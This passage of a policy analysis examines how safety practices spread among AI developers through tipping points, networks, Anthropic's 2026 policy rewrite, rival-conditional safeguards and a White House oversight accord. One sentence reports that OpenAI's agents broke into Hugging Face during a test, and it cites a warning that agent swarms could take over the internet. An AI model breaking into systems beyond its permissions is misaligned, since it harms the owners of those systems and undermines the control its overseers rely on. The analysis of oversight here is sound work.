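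Three of the six groups of ten changed, compared with none of the groups of 20 under the same incentives. Each member has more influence in a smaller group, which might make change easier in an industry with few leading firms. But the transitions were slow, and the groups of ten had the lowest average earnings in the experiment. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) concludes that even a move to a better norm can leave people worse off if it takes too long.

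In a model from *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018), pressure to conform slows the spread of a better norm at first but can speed it up once a majority has switched. If the pressure is too strong, the norm never starts to spread.

### Why no fixed percentage applies to a dozen unequal firms

The 25% figure has some support beyond a single experiment. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed simulations and empirical studies and found an average tipping point near 25%, with a range from 10% to 43%. But the review counts only cases in which a minority grew into a majority as tipping. The average therefore excludes any groups in which more than half the members must move first, and including them would raise it.

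With twelve firms, even an exact percentage would mean little, because one firm is 8% of the total. That is twice the gap between the largest minority that failed and the smallest that succeeded in the naming experiment. A more serious problem is that participants in both experiments were anonymous and had equal influence, while AI developers know one another and differ enormously in size.

Suppose one developer accounts for 45% of an industry's models and customers, another for 15% and ten small ones for 4% each. Insurers offer cheaper cover to firms that use a safety practice, but only while those firms make up at least a certain share of the industry. A firm that waits for the cheaper cover adopts the practice once it is available, and not before, even if the firm's own share would be enough to reach that minimum. It drops the practice if the cover ends. The table shows which firms could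 bring in the rest by adopting first, without waiting for the cover.

| Share needed | Leader alone (45%) | Ten small firms (40%) | Everyone except the leader (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | Enough | Not enough | Enough |
| 60% | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

If the required share is 43%, the leader can tip the industry alone, but the ten small firms can't, even though they are ten of the twelve firms. The other eleven can also tip it without the leader if enough of them adopt together. If the required share is 60%, the leader can't tip the industry alone, and the other eleven can't do it without the leader. If all twelve have adopted and the leader then drops the practice, the remaining 55% is too little to keep the others using it. If the ten small firms all dropped it instead, the two large firms would still have no reason to stop.

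A firm's adoption can also influence some firms more than others. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If friends count double, the share that has joined is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins too. A Chinese start-up might likewise give more weight to Alibaba than to Anthropic, so the firms that could lead American developers to adopt may not have the same effect on Chinese developers. This differs from contagion between neighbours, where a firm sees only the firms it deals with.

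When firms are unequal, asking which group could bring in the rest is more useful than asking what percentage must adopt. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) studies settings where each party's risk depends on the precautions of others. It defines a minimum critical coalition as the smallest group that can move everyone from a poor equilibrium to a better one. Their later paper, *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), applies the idea to countries and argues that a few might be able to get all the others to cut emissions.

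OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could form a coalition that leads other firms to adopt a common reporting format, if their planned standards body launches. They are less likely to lead others to delay releases, because a coalition's example alone brings in the rest only if adoption becomes more attractive to each firm as others adopt. That does not happen in a free-rider problem.

A coalition may also fail because some firms would never join. Efferson notes that tipping points may not exist in a population divided into groups with different identities, and that one group may value its own norm because the other group rejects it. If developers of open-weight models saw the common norm as a project of their closed competitors, they could resist it more as those competitors adopted it. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* points out that models that assume everyone has the same preferences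 can make tipping look easier than it is.

Uncertainty about the tipping point is another obstacle. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes work by Barrett and Dannenberg on countries trying to avoid a climate catastrophe. If they know the threshold, each large emitter has a reason to cut emissions when enough others do. If they don't, each again has a reason to free-ride on the others' cuts. Similarly, nobody knows how many developers would have to run full tests before insurers or regulators relied on the results. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing that it will accept a common report once developers with a stated share of the market use it.

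## Why did leading developers loosen some commitments in 2026 and make new ones?

A promise to slow down is hard to keep when rivals have made no such promise. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety framework, dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Later that year, several leading developers made new commitments, mostly to let outsiders or their own boards check their work. By December, six companies had agreed on dates for hiring auditors.

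### What Anthropic changed

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached the next capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include this commitment. It distinguishes between what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it recommends for the whole industry.

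Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ a good deal from its own plans for a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that every developer protect such a model so well that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. For its own part, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and send recommendations to policymakers. These protections, which it calls ASL-3, include filters that block dangerous requests and measures against the theft of model weights.

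Version 3.0 also added two kinds of document. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risks. In it, Anthropic must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals and does not treat them as binding.

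By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times without restoring the commitment to pause. In April it added that it might still pause in situations its specific promises don't cover. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight with the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. The same revision requires the company to disclose when it has redacted the public version.

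### What Anthropic promises if rivals do more or less

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself has plausibly caused. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms together normally brought a ninefold gain each year, they would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

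| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it reaches that level |
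| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises covers the situation Anthropic gives as its main reason for rewriting the policy, in which a competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic may go ahead in that case. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies its decision partly by the risk from other companies' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

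Anthropic has therefore promised to match stronger rivals under certain conditions, but it has not promised to hold back when rivals are weaker. It has kept its existing protections in either case.

Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, so the evidence requirements matter as much as the promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post that gives their own views and was published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite changed the starting point. From its second version on, the old policy set high safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The new policy sets a lower level and raises it if other companies do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

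Anthropic's rewrite of its policy has its largest effect where companies know little about one another. Suppose strong safeguards rate 8 out of 10, ordinary ones rate 6, and Anthropic has no clear lead. Under either policy, it must be at 8 if it knows that all its rivals are, and may be at 6 if it knows that one of them is. But if it can't tell what its rivals are doing, the old policy keeps it at 8 and the new one allows 6.

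### The case for dropping the pause, and the case against

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research at the frontier or influence policy.

In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic also described practical difficulties. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about when a model was dangerous. But its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, and passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments also acted more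 slowly than the company had hoped. And one firm may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that would stop the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's account is consistent with cheap practices spreading more easily than expensive ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. Its example apparently spread practices that a firm could afford to adopt alone, but it did not produce a shared willingness to stop development.

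The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is harder to establish. In Gan's model, where all the labs are alike, a lone pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, though much less than a limit on all of them would. Anthropic's argument also depends on the pausing firm being more careful than the firms that overtake it, or doing safety research that they would not replace. That may be true, but every developer in a race has reason to believe it about itself.

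Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation and might have brought in regulators. If Anthropic instead says in a Risk Report that the danger is too high but defends the release anyway, the reaction will probably be milder. Critics also complain that Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was binding, although a footnote allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund add that since Anthropic blames a lack of collective action, it should be pressing harder for regulation. They also say it could have promised minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for its most capable models.

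Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable to the new policy after studying it. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could also have kept the commitment and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's decision to change the commitment openly. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

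The argument that dropping the promise to pause was more honest is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused anyway, as Williams and Freund already thought likely. It is weaker if the promise would have made the company invest in safeguards earlier, so that it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Anthropic says the policy worked this way for ASL-3. The new Roadmap is meant to preserve that pressure, but the company faces only some embarrassment if it misses a goal.

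### Other companies' conditions

Before Anthropic's rewrite, other leading developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

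Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework places a model in the highest risk category only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. It has no separate clause about rivals, but once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer meets that condition. Meta's obligations can therefore weaken without the company deciding to relax them.

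The Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do the same. Imitation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the OpenAI clause is ten months older than Anthropic's new policy. All four companies faced the same competition, which could have led each to do so independently.

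### Three firms and two rounds

An example with invented numbers shows how differently these conditions can work. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, all have safeguards that rate 6 out of 10. In the first round, one or two of them change their safeguards for some outside reason. In the second, every firm applies the same clause and relaxes its safeguards as far as the clause allows.

| Clause that all three firms have | Safeguards of A, B, C after round 1 | After round 2 |
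|---|---|---|
| Match the strongest rival | 9, 6, 6 | 9, 9, 9 |
| May relax to one level above the weakest rival | 6, 6, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Match rivals only if all of them are at 8 or higher | 8, 6, 6 | 8, 6, 6 |
| Match rivals only if all of them are at 8 or higher | 8, 8, 6 | 8, 8, 8 |

A duty to match the strongest rival raises every firm's level when one firm improves, whereas a right to relax spreads only declines. If A rose from 6 to 9 under a right to relax, the others would have no duty to follow, and A could drop back to 7. OpenAI's clause resembles this right, although its condition about overall risk could stop the decline earlier. Its requirement to remain more protective than the weaker developer keeps A and B at 3 instead of 2.

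Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals on highly capable models works like the clause in the last two rows. If only one firm improves its safeguards, the other two don't have to follow, because each still has a rival at 6. If two firms improve, the third has to match them. All three could also stay at 6 indefinitely without breaking a promise, so this is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Anthropic's promise therefore takes effect only after other firms have strengthened their safeguards.

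Anthropic also promises to try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than the competitor paid. If one rival has strong safeguards and another has weak ones, Anthropic must try to copy the strong rival's affordable safeguards, but it need not delay a model until it matches the more expensive ones. Affordable practices could then spread from the most careful firm, while the least careful firm at the frontier determines how long the others delay their models.

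The condition on Anthropic's promise covers only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will. Weak safeguards at a smaller developer that is well behind therefore do not release Anthropic from the promise, but they could start to matter if that developer catches up.

### The call to slow down

Seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for slower AI development. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed to the first part whatever others did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that the company will give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to that of employees. The evaluators are to report on incidents, assess models during training and verify that the company follows its safety measures.

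According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei saw little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023. He argued that models at the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so there was less to learn from studying them. He now thinks that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for safety research.

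Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports. Elon Musk also agreed and recirculated his proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body, which had led to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Altman's promise was the most concrete of these replies, but none of the three announced that his company would slow down by a stated amount.

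The race models predict this pattern. A firm can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it may lose customers to rivals if it slows down alone. Giving evaluators access could still make a slowdown easier to agree on later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace more easily when they can see one another's progress, and Anthropic's promises about competitors also depend on such evidence. To provide it, evaluators would have to publish enough for other companies to rely on.

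A series of accidents probably explains much of the timing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking for government help in pacing automated AI development. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In Han and colleagues' race model, increasing the risk to a careless firm itself can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Public accidents and staff departures may have had some of this effect, since they hurt the company responsible as well as everyone else.

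### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of five companies and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways
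2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord focuses on audits and oversight, which most companies had been slow to adopt. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps. The accord therefore partly records existing practice.

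The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord also does not limit the pace of development, though Amodei had called for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier.

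Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He has opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Meta could sign because the accord left each firm in charge of its own controls, which also makes compliance hard to compare across firms.

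Microsoft and Amazon took part in the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both have published frontier safety frameworks, so the fact that they didn't sign doesn't mean they reject safety practices in general. The accord also has no Chinese or European signatory.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. For the fourth layer, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA quotes a weaker promise, that companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

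The dates make at least part of the accord easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has announced a timetable or named an auditor, but they may not be able to tell whether its internal standards are good. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In early December the first deadline was still weeks away, so the accord had not yet produced any required result. The government's task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

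### Did smaller developers follow?

In 2026, leading developers weakened their pledges to pause and moved toward more outside checking. There is little evidence that smaller developers did either, and no smaller developer signed the White House accord. Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work when deciding who must submit a safety analysis.

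A few firms outside the leading group adopted new practices or pledges late in the year. Moonshot removed cyberattack data from its training in October, and Cohere and Mistral signed the international call for AI safety in November. These moves came after Amodei's essay, but that is weak evidence that the essay influenced them. Moonshot's safeguard changes its own model and requires no outside review, and signing a broad call commits a company to little. Other small firms may still have quietly weakened their policies or never written any.

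DeepSeek's first risk policy, published on the day of the December meeting in Washington, makes the company's obligations depend on its rivals, as the leaders' policies do. Its strictest conditions apply only to models that match the leading closed systems. If the leaders slow down, as Amodei proposes, DeepSeek could catch up sooner and have to meet those conditions, even if its models were no more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

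## Where do network models fit the AI industry, and where do they fail?

DeepSeek's obligations depend on the best models anywhere, whoever built them. In a network model, by contrast, a firm responds only to the firms it is linked to. Such a model can explain how a practice spreads if four conditions hold. An observer must be able to tell which firms are linked. A firm must be able to see what the firms linked to it do, and its choices must depend on what they do. The links must also change more slowly than the practices, or the network will change before a practice can spread through it.

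Four kinds of link could carry safety practices between AI developers.

| Link | Can outsiders map it? | How it could affect a firm's practice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluators | Partly, when developers name them | An evaluator brings methods from one client to the next | Months to years |
| Cloud hosts | Mostly, since the largest deals are public | A host can set conditions for the models it runs | Years |
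| Staff moves | Partly, from public announcements | New employees know how their last employer ran its tests | The knowledge outlasts the move |
| Base models and models built on them | Often, when the builder names the base | The builder inherits the base model's safeguards, and may remove them | Until a newer base replaces it |

It is uncertain how much these links change what firms do. Bengio and colleagues report that closed developers often adopt safeguards first developed for open-weight models, and that open developers learn from closed ones, but nobody has established which links spread these methods. A link can even reduce safety work, since a company that builds on a careful supplier's AI model may do less of its own, as in Tsoy's model.

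Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals, OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards and DeepSeek's release levels are the clearest written evidence that developers respond to one another. All three refer to frontier developers in general, not to links between particular firms. If every firm responds to every other, a network adds nothing to a threshold model like Granovetter's.

Visibility is also limited, because a developer can see that a rival has published a framework but usually not whether the rival follows it, and open-weight developers report few of their safeguards. The last condition is the easiest to meet, at least for cloud hosts, because their agreements run for years while safety policies can change within months. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July.

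### Races between firms with unequal connections

The best-connected firms could matter more than the number of adopters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, tested this by placing Han and colleagues' race between safe and unsafe developers on several networks. Each firm races separately against each of its neighbours and adds up its earnings. The simulation then repeatedly picks a firm A and one of its neighbours, B. If their earnings are *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub>, A copies B's behaviour with probability

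1 / (1 + exp(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>))

In a short race for a large prize, earnings differ so much that a firm nearly always copies a neighbour that earns more.

In the simplest network, 100 firms all raced against one another. In a second, 1,024 firms were arranged on a grid, each with four neighbours. The researchers also built networks of 1,000 firms with an average of four links each, in which a few firms, called hubs, had far more links than the rest. They generated ten of these networks with each of two methods and ran the simulation 25 times on each network.

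The grid gave almost the same results as the network where every firm competed with every other. Networks with hubs had much less unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk, where all firms would do better if all were safe but unsafe behaviour normally spreads. The reduction was larger when a firm's neighbours also raced against one another.

The race payoffs given earlier suggest why. At a setback risk of 0.5, a safe firm gains 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gains 1.5 against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one. Suppose a hub has 40 neighbours, half of them safe.

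| Hub's behaviour | Earnings at first | Earnings after all its neighbours copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 40 |
| Unsafe | 45 | 30 |

A neighbour with only two links can earn at most 3, so it copies the hub whether the hub is safe or unsafe. An unsafe hub then loses the safe rivals it was exploiting, while a safe hub gains safe partners and earns more. If a safe hub and an unsafe hub compare earnings after this, the unsafe one copies the safe one. But the unsafe hub earns more at first, so safety may not win if they compare too early.

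This advantage depends on a firm's earnings growing with its number of links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of links, networks with hubs behaved much like uniform ones. The condition is plausible for a company that competes in many separate markets, but not for a single race to build the most powerful AI, where a company that beats 40 rivals still wins only one prize.

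The benefit of hubs also varied with the risk of a setback and the length of the race. It was greatest when the risk was about 0.65 to 0.78, and hubs did not help at the low end of the middle range. When the prize was very distant, the best-connected firms preferred unsafe development, and networks with hubs had more of it, sometimes even where the firms would have done better if all had developed safely.

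Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some hubs permanently safe, whatever they earned. In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the other firms. In long races, a single permanently safe firm (0.1% of the population) placed in the largest hub was usually enough to make every firm safe. Where all firms raced against one another, permanently safe firms had very little effect.

That last result is probably the most relevant to the leading AI developers, since they mostly compete for the same customers. Even if their links were uneven, a dozen firms are too few to have hubs like those in the simulations. A standard approximation for one of the two kinds of network gives the largest hub among 1,000 firms about 63 links, 16 times the average, but the largest among twelve firms only about seven, less than twice the average. The researchers used no data on real developers and acknowledge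 that the true network is unknown.

A network that included the many companies building products on a few developers' AI models would have real hubs. But most of those companies are the hubs' customers, not their rivals in a race. They might copy the hubs' practices for other reasons, which would need a different model.

In a small industry, a researcher could investigate every link between firms instead of assuming a random network, since twelve firms form only 66 possible pairs. Simulations on the actual network would still be sensitive to each firm's peculiarities, which would not average out across so few firms.

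### Did developers copy one another or meet the same deadline?

Even a complete map of the links between firms would not prove that practices spread through those links. If two linked firms adopt the same practice in the same month, one may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same outside event. They may also have formed the link because they were already alike.

The published frameworks are a good example. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR had counted twelve by March and counted twelve again in December. If twelve is the right total, at most five companies had a framework at the end of 2024.

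| Period | Length | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to December 2024 | 16 months | At most 5 |
| January to March 2025 | 3 months | At least 7 |
| April to December 2025 | 9 months | 0 |

Copying and a shared deadline should leave different traces.

| | If firms copied one another | If firms met a shared deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each firm follows those it has links with | Many firms adopt around the same date |
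| Who adopts | Linked firms, including some that never signed | Mainly signatories |
| After the deadline | Adoption continues as more firms see adopters | Adoption slows or stops |
| Content | Closest to that of linked firms | Closest to what the pledge requested |

The timing looks much more like a response to the deadline than like contagion. All twelve companies had signed the pledge, and publication stopped soon after the summit even though eight signatories had not published a framework. A diffusion model fitted to the rising total in early 2025 would have wrongly attributed the deadline's effect to contagion and predicted more adopters by the end of the year.

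The first few frameworks are harder to explain by a deadline, since Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the Seoul summit. These two may still have responded to a common source, because METR had proposed the idea to developers in general. Later firms could work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, so copying may have shaped the content of their frameworks even if the timing was due to the deadline.

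METR's list of the dangers that each framework covers allows a small test of whether practices spread through ties between firms. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover cyberattacks and eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, so coverage of these dangers is too uniform to show who copied whom. Only six cover AI that automates AI research. Four of those six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, date from before 2025. The other two come from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and its long-time cloud host, and Amazon, which has the same relationship with Anthropic.

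Copying along cloud links would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of copying. If two of the seven later firms had covered automated research by chance, they could have been any of 21 pairs, and anyone who looks for patterns afterwards will find some. Microsoft and Amazon also develop advanced models and may have worried about automated research for their own reasons. G42, in which Microsoft has invested, does not cover automated research.

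DeepSeek is a more plausible case of copying, because it never signed the pledge and published its policy only in December 2026, long after the February 2025 deadline. But the policy's familiar if-then form does not show which company DeepSeek learned from, or whether a regulator or customer had asked for such a document.

### Firms that bargain, and governments that act on all of them

In most of the diffusion models, a firm adjusts to what others are doing. Real developers also look ahead and negotiate. The two firms that were stuck not adopting in the first coordination game could agree to adopt on the same day, without needing an early adopter or a chain of imitation.

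*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists steps that AI companies could agree on directly, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents to one another, sharing computing power for safety work and pausing if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Such agreements are practical because there are so few leading companies, and would not be among thousands of firms.

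The best defense of network models is that bargaining has limits too. Felstead argues that companies may avoid even useful cooperation for fear of breaking antitrust law, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what the law allows. Smaller developers also have little part in the leaders' negotiations and must each decide whether to follow the resulting agreements, so a diffusion model may describe them better than it describes the leaders.

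Laws are another problem for network models because they can change many firms' choices at once without any firm influencing another. California's SB 53 binds every large frontier developer regardless of what its partners do. A modeller can treat such a law as an outside influence and then ask whether the practice spreads to exempt firms that deal with the covered ones. This is reasonable, but the network then explains only the adoption that the law doesn't require.

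Safety practices also have many parts, whereas a network model usually includes only one or two. METR counts nine elements, which can be combined in 512 ways, far more than there are developers to observe. Modelling each practice separately makes the problem manageable. It would also let cheap practices spread in the model while expensive ones don't, but it would miss cases where one practice makes another easier. For example, a good test makes it easier to apply a rule about when to halt.

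### What members of Responsible Care did

Network models fail most seriously when they count firms that have adopted a practice only on paper as adopters. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-measured example. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created it in October 1989, when public trust in the industry was low after accidents such as the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste, for instance, but let them decide by how much. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

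King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. American law required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

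Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, but so were firms that polluted more than others of the same size and type. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. In the main analysis, members' yearly improvement in relative emissions was 0.045 lower than that of non-members, about a ninth of the usual variation between firms and years. The difference was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

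Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to firms outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the industry's improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production. Much of the improvement may therefore have had a common cause.

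A network model that treated membership as adoption would have been badly wrong here. Members were closely linked through the thousands of meetings and other forums the association held each year, and every member had formally adopted the codes. These conditions favor the spread of better methods, but King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement. Joining could also protect a careless firm by making it look like the others.

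Members may also have improved more slowly because they reported their emissions more accurately or had already made the easiest reductions. The study measured toxic emissions, but the codes also covered other things, such as preparation for emergencies. None of this is evidence that the programme worked, but it leaves open how much of the slower improvement resulted from membership.

A defender of network models could count publishing a code and following it as two separate practices. That would improve the models, provided someone can observe whether companies follow the code. Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. King and Lenox cite research that credits the industry's own safety institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to supervise, those companies competed less, and a government regulator could punish the ones that ignored it. The regulator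 once ordered a shutdown after the institute shared its assessment.

By 2002, the association had replaced Responsible Care's original codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

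### How secure routing spread

Internet routing fits a network model much better, because its links are real connections. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities and others. Each network sends its neighbours information about which addresses it can reach. An operator can send false information, by accident or to intercept traffic, and neighbouring networks may accept it and pass it on.

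The two main defences are origin authentication and path validation. In origin authentication, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record that states which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record. Path validation checks the whole route, but it works only if every network along the route has adopted it, so a single gap can prevent many pairs of networks from using a secure route. Suppose networks A, B, C, D and E form a line and all but C have adopted path validation. Only two pairs, A with B and D with E, can use a secure route. If C adopts it too, all ten pairs can.

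*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2012) models this kind of technology. In the model, a network adopts once doing so would place it in a large enough connected group of adopters, so distant adopters matter as well as neighbours. The paper also gives a method for choosing early adopters that would lead everyone else to follow. The method requires a rough idea of how large a group each network would need before adopting, which Goldberg and Liu note is private business information. A regulator choosing the first AI developers to adopt a practice would have the same difficulty.

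How much partial adoption protects also depends on how firms use what they have adopted. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) used a map of 39,056 networks to simulate attacks in which the attacker falsely claims a direct connection to its victim. With origin authentication alone, at least 60% of networks on average still chose a genuine route. They then calculated what path validation could add, using a survey of 100 network operators about how highly they would rank security when choosing routes.

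| Where operators rank security | Operators who chose this | Highest possible share on genuine routes | Gain for major content providers with about half of networks secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | Nearly 100% | At least 26 points |
| Below cost | 20% | 89% | At least 9.4 points |
| Below cost and length of route | 41% | 75% | At least 4 points |

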